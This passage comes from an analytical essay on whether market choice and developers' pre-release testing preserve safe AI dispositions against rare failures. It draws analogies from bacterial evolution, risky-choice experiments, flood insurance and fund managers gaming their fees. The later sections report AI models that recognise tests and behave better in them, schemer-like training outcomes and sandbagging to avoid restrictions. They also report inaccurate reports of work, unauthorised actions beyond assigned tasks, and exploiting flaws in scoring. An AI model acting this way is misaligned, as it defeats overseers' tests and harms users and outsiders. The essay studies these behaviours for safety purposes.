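Other experiments point to selection. In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) moved four populations to fresh food every 56 hours, so the bacteria ran short of food but never for long. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer, after about 40 generations. In the hypothetical example, random mutation would have affected only 0.4% of cells by then. The researchers sequenced five isolates that made fewer spores, and all five had mutations in the chain of signals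 that starts spore formation. Four of them had different mutations in the same gene.

Chance rarely damages the same gene so many times so quickly. Frequently renewing the food favored cells that delayed making a spore, because they could grow as soon as food returned. A smaller number of colonies kept making spores, and made them faster than before, without any genetic change that the researchers could find.

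Selection also appears to have acted on a related bacterium that laboratories had cultured for decades as a harmless stand-in for anthrax. *Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* reports that nine of 38 mutations affected genes that control spore formation or the slowdown in growth that precedes it, although fewer than 5% of genes in *B. subtilis* have any regulatory role.

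The outcome also varies with the environment. Maughan, Callicotte and colleagues (2006), in *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis*, studied a different ability, growth on minimal nutrients, which every population lost. Selection caused the loss in one environment, but the data did not settle the cause in the other. In another rich-medium experiment, reported in *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication*, the bacteria kept the ability to make spores.

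### The cost of keeping an unused trait

Even a gene that a cell never uses takes energy to copy. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, asked whether this saving is large enough for selection to favour deleting unused spore genes. They compared the rate at which useful deletions take over a population with the rate for neutral changes of a single DNA letter. If z is twice the effective population size times the advantage of a deletion, the ratio of the two rates is

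0.36 × z / (1 − exp(−z)).

The factor is 0.36 because deletions arise about a third as often as single-letter changes. The ratio reaches 1 when z is about 2.6. In a population with an effective size of 100 million, a deletion needs an advantage of only about one in 77 million to reach that point. Karakoç and colleagues estimate that deleting about 1,000 letters, the length of a typical gene, saves enough energy to provide this advantage. They still regard the balance between decay and selection as unresolved.

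By contrast, in a market with only a few dozen AI lineages, chance outweighs small differences in value, so selection would not reliably eliminate a slightly disadvantageous safe disposition or preserve a slightly beneficial one. Bacterial experiments can show that both routes to loss occur, but their rates depend on population sizes and mutation rates that have no close counterpart in AI.

One result from the 6,000-generation experiment bears on an assumption of the market model. *Increased Fitness and Alteration of Metabolic Pathways during Bacillus subtilis Evolution* (Maughan and Nicholson, 2011) reports that bacteria forming unusually small colonies took over four of the five populations between generations 1,000 and 2,000. Brown, Fishwick and colleagues describe one such strain, which could no longer make spores, swim or produce several of its own nutrients but outcompeted its ancestor.

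A variant that does better in ordinary conditions can thus spread even if it lacks a trait that matters only in rare conditions, whether or not losing the trait helped. The market model assumes that two systems differ in only one disposition, but new AI versions differ in many ways, so an unrelated improvement could likewise outweigh s.

Strong selection may also fail because there are no inherited differences to select among. In an earlier experiment, Maughan and Nicholson selected five bacterial populations for spore formation over 5,000 generations, and none became better at it (*Stochastic Processes Influence Stationary-Phase Decisions in Bacillus subtilis*, 2004). They concluded that random fluctuations inside cells, which offspring do not inherit, determine which cells make spores. Likewise, choosers can't select for a safe disposition if every system on sale behaves the same way in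 the rare situation.

### Rare losses learned from experience

We can use genes to test whether rarity weakens selection, but not whether people notice and respond to rare losses. Psychologists have used simple gambles to study that. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), half of 100 students read descriptions of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw no descriptions and instead pressed buttons on a screen to draw sample payoffs from each option, for as long as they liked, before making one real choice.

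One of the choices closely resembles the choice between the safe and risky systems. The safe option was a certain loss of 3 points. The risky option was a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2, so the safe option was slightly better. Of the students who had read the description, 64% chose the safe option, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by sampling.

The students who sampled typically drew about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times from each option. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Anyone who does see it sees it in at least one of seven draws, or 14%, which is above its true rate. If the loss has a 1% chance per draw, 93% of people never see it and the other 7% greatly overestimate how often it happens.

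These errors cancel out in the average estimate but may not in people's choices. A person who overestimates the risk can leave the risky option only once, however large the error, while everyone who has seen no loss has a reason to stay. The copying model has the same weakness when the chance of switching levels off for large differences.

Pooling reports would remove this sampling error, so it matters whether the neglect has other causes. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report that Fox and Hadar attributed the discrepancy to sampling error, but they argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. People can also neglect the rare loss when they receive feedback after every real choice, which is closer to renewing a subscription. When Barron and Erev (2003) repeatedly offered people a choice between the same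 certain loss and the same gamble, people chose the gamble 60% of the time.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, is the largest review. It covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, taken from the 28 publications collected in *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018). Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the biggest cause of the gap between description and experience. But a gap remained when there was almost no sampling error, so better access to incident records should reduce the neglect of rare losses but may not end it.

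The main counterevidence, from the same research, is that people who read about a rare event and its probability tend to give it more weight than its probability warrants. Choosers who read that a system destroys records in one case out of 10,000 may therefore react more strongly than the formula predicts, while choosers who rely on their own years of use without trouble react less strongly. The average across the two groups could be above or below s.

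Laboratory gambles show the direction of the error much better than its size in a real market. In these experiments the stakes are small, the results appear at once, and a rare event usually has a chance of several per cent per draw. An AI user might have thousands of uneventful interactions before the first failure. Large firms also buy software through committees and security reviews, and the reviewers may look up failure rates that an individual would never learn.

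### Flood insurance after a flood

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied real purchases of flood insurance, which people renew each year. He combined policy records from across the United States with records of large regional floods from 1990 to 2007, and followed communities before and after they were hit. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell back to its former level over roughly nine years.

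Communities that had not been flooded but received the same television news also bought more insurance, with an increase about a third as large as in the flooded communities. News can therefore change what people buy even when they have suffered no loss. These people's chooser's share, k, in the market formula is zero for that flood, so they presumably bought more because the news changed their estimate of their own risk.

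One flood barely changes the long-run chance of another, so someone who knew an area's full flood history would hardly revise their estimate of the risk after one more. The jump in demand for flood insurance therefore suggests that people overreact to recent floods or had neglected the risk before. Gallagher found that the pattern best fitted a model in which people learn from floods but forget older ones, or never knew about them.

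The market formula discounts a failure for the time before people learn of it, but has no term for this forgetting afterwards. The omission hardly matters if failures become public every week, because new reports replace the old ones. It matters more for a worldwide crisis that comes once a decade. If the reaction starts at full strength and fades steadily to nothing over nine years, its average strength over a ten-year cycle is 45% of the peak.

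Floods are a useful comparison because they are rare and hit many people at once, but people can drop flood insurance without changing anything else. Leaving an AI provider may mean moving files, retraining staff and rebuilding software. Choosers who have switched might not return as soon as the memory of a scare fades, so a brief reaction could have a lasting effect on market shares. The effort of switching might also prevent any reaction to a moderate scare.

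### Fund managers who hide rare losses

Even careful choosers may be unable to tell a safe option from a risky one by its record. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) analyses this problem for investors who want to pay skilled fund managers and avoid unskilled ones. An unskilled manager can take bets that earn a little in most years but lose nearly everything in a rare bad year, and until that year comes, the fund's results look like those of a skilled manager.

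Suppose a manager makes a bet each year that gains 11% with a probability of 90% and otherwise loses the whole fund. The average gain is about zero. Yet the manager has a 59% chance of going five years without a loss, which would grow the fund by 69%. If 100 managers do this independently, about 59 will have such a record, and an investor who looks only at returns can't distinguish them from skilled managers.

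Foster and Young proved that no payment scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after a loss does not solve the problem either, unless investors can see what the manager has invested in.

The risky AI system has the same pattern of results, with a small gain in most years from its everyday advantage and a rare large loss. A good record over a few years is therefore weak evidence of a safe disposition, and the remedy is likewise to stage the rare situation and see how the system behaves. The parallel is incomplete because a fund manager can deliberately copy a skilled rival's results, whereas a developer may not know that its system has the disposition. The paper is also a mathematical argument about what dishonest managers could do, and does not measure how many do it or how often investors are fooled.

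### The market after the 2026 incidents

The security incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of the model in the AI market itself. OpenAI was still gaining business customers in September.

Growth alone does not show that customers were indifferent, because demand was already rising. Suppose a company would have grown by 20% in a quarter, but an incident drove away 5% of its customers. It would still grow by 14%, and an outsider who did not know the 20% figure could not tell from that growth that the incident had driven customers away.

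Comparing market shares removes the effect of overall market growth, but shares also change for many other reasons. Suppose news of an incident makes choosers value a company's service 1% less. If the switching sensitivity, β, is 10 per year, the log ratio of the company's market share to its rivals' share falls by 0.1 a year. Over the ten weeks between OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack and the end of September, the fall would be 0.019, and a company with 40% of the market would lose about half a percentage point. OpenAI's share of businesses rose by more than twice that much in September alone.

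If unrelated events move the log ratio by about 1 in a typical year, as in the earlier comparison of selection with chance, they move it by about 0.44 over ten weeks. The effect of the incidents would have to be about twice that to stand out clearly. With β at 10, choosers would have to value the service 46% less than before. With β at 2, even losing all of its value would not be enough. The flat response therefore rules out a mass departure but gives almost no evidence about whether a loss of trust lowered the service's value by a few per cent.

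Contracts slow the response further. If customers sign for a year at a time and renewals are spread evenly, only about a fifth could leave in those ten weeks without breaking a contract. If one in ten of these left, the company would lose 2% of its customers, less than OpenAI gained among American businesses in September.

There is also no clean comparison group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had incidents, and if customers lost the same amount of trust in each, the companies' relative market shares would not change. For seven weeks, from 30 July to 18 September, the public knew about OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents but not Google's. A researcher could look for customers moving to Google in that period, but could probably detect only a large shift in so short a time.

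Buyers' reactions might show up in contract terms before they show up in revenue, since a worried buyer can stay and demand better protection. The better terms that US government buyers got from OpenAI in April 2026 are not evidence of such a reaction, because they came before the attack on Hugging Face.

The model predicts little market response to incidents that mostly harmed outsiders. The response would also be small if nobody cared about rare failures, or if customers cared a great deal but only about harm to themselves.

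The effect of the QuitGPT boycott rose quickly and then partly faded, which looks more like the response to floods. But the boycott was caused by a widely publicized business decision, and a hidden disposition that surfaces once in ten years would give choosers no such event to react to until the first failure.

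## Adding the selection that developers do before release

The market model covers how choosers select among the systems on sale, but developers decide which systems go on sale. They can train a bad disposition out of a system or hold the system back. If they do this well, it may not matter that the selection strength, s, is often too small for market choice to remove a once-a-decade failure. To do it well, they need to be able to detect the rare behaviour, and competition must leave them free to select for safety.

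### Competition or domestication

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will override developers' intentions. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin considered sufficient for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, because many different ones exist, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to pursue their own interests with little regard for people. For example, if one company tells its system never to break the law and a rival tells its system only to avoid getting caught, the rival's system has more options and does better whenever breaking the law would help.

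Rarity weakens this pressure too. If breaking the law helps only once in ten years, and is then worth 0.1 years of service, the unscrupulous system has an everyday advantage, b, of 0.01. But Hendrycks also describes companies that check an AI system's work closely at first and stop after months or years without needing to correct it, and a disposition that appears once in ten years produces this kind of record.

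Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Evolution in the wild proceeds mostly by small, unplanned changes, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes with some idea of their effects, and borrow improvements from one another. Boudry and Friederich compare this with domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility. They argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. However, they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

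The comparison with domestication is convincing for behaviour that developers see often. A breeder can select for tameness because a bad-tempered animal soon reveals itself. But a breeder could hardly select against a dog that bites once in ten years without a safe way to provoke the bite. For rare dispositions, the reply to Hendrycks therefore depends on how well developers' tests can trigger the behaviour.

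### Same behaviour, different motives

Training is itself a selection process. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The behavioral selection model looks at the recurring internal processes that drive a system's actions, which it calls cognitive patterns. A pattern leads to actions, the actions earn a score, and a high score makes the pattern more likely to survive training and influence what the system does in use. The model predicts that the surviving patterns will be those that do most to bring about their own survival. Three kinds of pattern fit this description:

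- **Fitness-seekers** aim at the score itself, or at being selected.
- **Schemers** want to achieve some long-term goal and score well in training because that gives them influence later.
- **Kludges** are bundles of aims that happen to score well in training, such as flattering the user.

All three produce the same behaviour in training, which is whatever scores highest. They can produce very different behaviour in use, because a high score no longer requires the same actions or no longer matters.

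Suppose three versions of the file manager always ask before destroying records. One asks to protect the records, another because asking raised its score in training, and the third because the word "delete" triggers a habit of asking. Then an overnight job calls for the same destruction in different words, with nobody there to answer questions or give a score. Only the first version is likely to wait until morning. If all three would have passed the developer's tests, a developer who was 90% sure of having the first version before testing should still be only 90% sure afterwards.

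The model leaves out how a system's motives might change through reflection. Its proponents also expect motives to change during use as copies gain memory and communicate more, much as culture has shaped human motives in ways that ancestral selection doesn't explain. A disposition could therefore change after the developer's last test.

### How often tests miss a rare failure

The fidelity of a test, φ, is the system's failure probability in the test divided by its failure probability in the real situation, q. If φ is 1, the system fails as often in the test as in reality. If φ is 0.1, it fails a tenth as often, perhaps because it usually recognizes the test and behaves better. The chance that n independent tests all miss the failure is

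(1 − φq)^n.

With q at 0.3, the chance that all 20 tests miss the behavior is 0.08% if φ is 1 and 54% if φ is 0.1. To keep that chance at or below 5%, a developer needs at least nine tests in the first case and 99 in the second.

Tests reduce the supply of risky versions. In the earlier calculation, retraining removed the safe disposition from 1% of systems in each half-year generation. If the developer repairs or withholds every version that fails a test, this rate falls to 1% × (1 − φq)^n. The table combines this lower rate with market selection. The switching sensitivity, β, is 10 as before, but q is 0.3 instead of 1, so s is three-tenths of its earlier value.

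| Testing before release | Chance that all 20 tests miss | Systems lacking the safe disposition, fast case | Systems lacking the safe disposition, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 70% | all, eventually |
| φ = 0.1 | 54% | 38% | all, eventually |
| φ = 0.5 | 3.9% | 2.7% | 95% |
| φ = 1 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 2% |

Twenty good tests preserve the safe disposition far better than the market does, keeping it in 98% of systems even in the slow case, where market selection is almost absent. But the developer can only test situations it has thought of, and it must act on the results. If it ignores half of the failures it finds, even tests with perfect fidelity leave 35% of systems without the safe disposition in the fast case.

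The tests must also be independent. Suppose the system recognizes half of all tests and never fails in those, so that φ is 0.5. If it recognizes each test separately, 20 tests all miss the failure 3.9% of the time. If all 20 follow the same template, so that the system recognizes either all or none, they all miss it 50% of the time.

### How often models recognize tests

To estimate how often models recognize that they are being tested, researchers read the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra showed this awareness more often than earlier models. The figures below come from OpenAI's simulations of its employees' coding work and from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

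| Setting | Model | Reasoning that showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

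This awareness can arise without any training on safety tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of safety tests in which o3, an older model, recognized that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% while it was learning to solve harder problems. That stage of training included no such tests.

If Astra recognized 50.6% of tests and never failed in those, φ would be about 0.49. Twenty independent tests would then miss a failure with q = 0.3 about 4% of the time, and a developer could compensate by running twice as many tests. But models may also recognize tests without writing it down. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an online critique, makes this argument about one of Astra's best results. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given so much awareness and only three days of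 testing.

Recognition lowers φ only if it makes the system behave better, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity that accompanies recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that the model's stated awareness of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. The unaltered tests may therefore have missed failures, although interfering with a model's internal activity can also change its behaviour in other ways. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, says that suppressing awareness made the model cooperate more with human misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. φ may thus differ between dispositions of the same model.

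Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated coding work, and spoken awareness of being tested doesn't explain the difference. Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had 57% fewer flags than Sol.

Fidelity can also be greater than 1. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reason a lot about how they will be graded. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests exaggerated the danger. This may be because a model takes more risks when it thinks nothing in the test is real. Still, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

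The available measurements are therefore consistent with φ being well below 1 or somewhat above it. Calculating φ also requires knowing how often the system fails in reality, which nobody has observed for a once-a-decade situation. A developer can estimate φ roughly from more frequent situations, but has to assume that the system recognizes a staged version of the rare situation about as easily as it recognizes staged versions of the frequent ones.

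### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them.

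Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorized action. In the market model, persistence is part of the everyday advantage b, and customers would probably have noticed it long before most of the unauthorized actions. Because OpenAI gave up this advantage before any customers had suffered losses, traced them to the system and switched, the revelation delay and the replacement rate played no part.

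After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It did not shelve the whole GPT-6.1 series, since its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) reports safety tests of another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

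According to the new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognizing tests. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reports, so the problem remained. If the new model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the similar scores could also hide a decline in alignment.

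The case shows that a developer will sometimes reject a commercially useful model because of its own test results. But it is weak evidence about once-a-decade failures, because the faults were common enough to appear in ordinary internal testing. The decision may also have been fairly easy. Customers got an improved Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for its security incidents. OpenAI might decide differently about a fault that would take a year to repair and that most customers would never encounter.

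Other developers may not select as strictly. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, a company that assesses AI risks, tested how often models exploit a flaw in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra but 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such differences allow the competition that worries Hendrycks, because careless developers can keep supplying risky systems even if careful ones withhold theirs, so selecting against those systems is still left to the market.

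### When common behaviour affects the rare case

Developers and customers select strongly on what AI systems do every day. If one disposition governs both common and rare situations, this selection reaches the rare case as well. A system that checks with its user before every important step would probably also check before the one that comes once in ten years. We can add this effect to the formula:

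total selection = s + r × s(common),

where s(common) is the selection strength on the common behaviour. The correlation r measures how far the systems that behave well in the common situation also behave well in the rare one. Animal breeders use the same reasoning when selecting for one trait changes another. Using r directly assumes that systems differ by about as much in both kinds of behaviour. Otherwise we have to rescale it.

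Even a small correlation can matter. For the failure that happened every working day, s was 0.25. An r of 0.04 adds 0.01, which roughly doubles the total for the once-a-decade failure in the fast case. In the slow case, an r of about 0.001 doubles it. But if r is −0.04, selection on the common behaviour cancels all of the once-a-decade failure's own s in the fast case and favours the risky system in the slow case. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of a negative r, since greater persistence came with more unauthorized action.

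If the safe disposition itself prevents small everyday mistakes, that benefit already belongs in b, and counting it again in the extra term's r would exaggerate selection. The extra term adds nothing if all the systems on sale handle the common situation equally well, because s(common) is then zero, however strong the correlation. Carry-over therefore helps most while ordinary behaviour is still poor. It can also disappear if the two behaviours become separate, as happened in Wang and DuBose's simulations.

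Several recent tests suggest that r is positive. In one, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a decoy outside the assigned target, which the model could attack to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had not designed any training exercises for this test, but it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. In another test, which OpenAI created after Astra's training ended, Sol tried to get around a warning or barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

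The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite in another test of whether models attack something outside their assigned task. It simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and Mint reports that it was more likely to do so than Sol. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, but developers can write such instructions only for situations they have foreseen.

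Bad behaviour can carry over too. The Longterm Wiki describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, in which training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it misbehave in areas far from coding. This does not always happen. OpenAI found no sign of a generally malicious character in o3 during its problem-solving training, although the model misbehaved in many of the safety tests.

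The rest of o3's training, which included alignment training, had uneven effects. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test that pushed the model towards falsifying a log, but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test of whether it would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions on its use. OpenAI does not yet know whether the improvement came from better motives or from o3 reasoning about the test but no longer writing that reasoning down.

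These comparisons involve one or two models at a time, and any two models that differ on both tests give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. To estimate r, researchers would need to run the same common and rare situations on many systems, preferably from separate lineages. Gray Swan's tracker already scores models from many developers on 17 indicators, which would allow a first estimate for pairs of common behaviours. The score for a once-a-decade situation would have to come from staged tests. If the systems recognize those tests and behave better in them, they will look more alike in the rare situation than they are, and the estimate of r will be unreliable.
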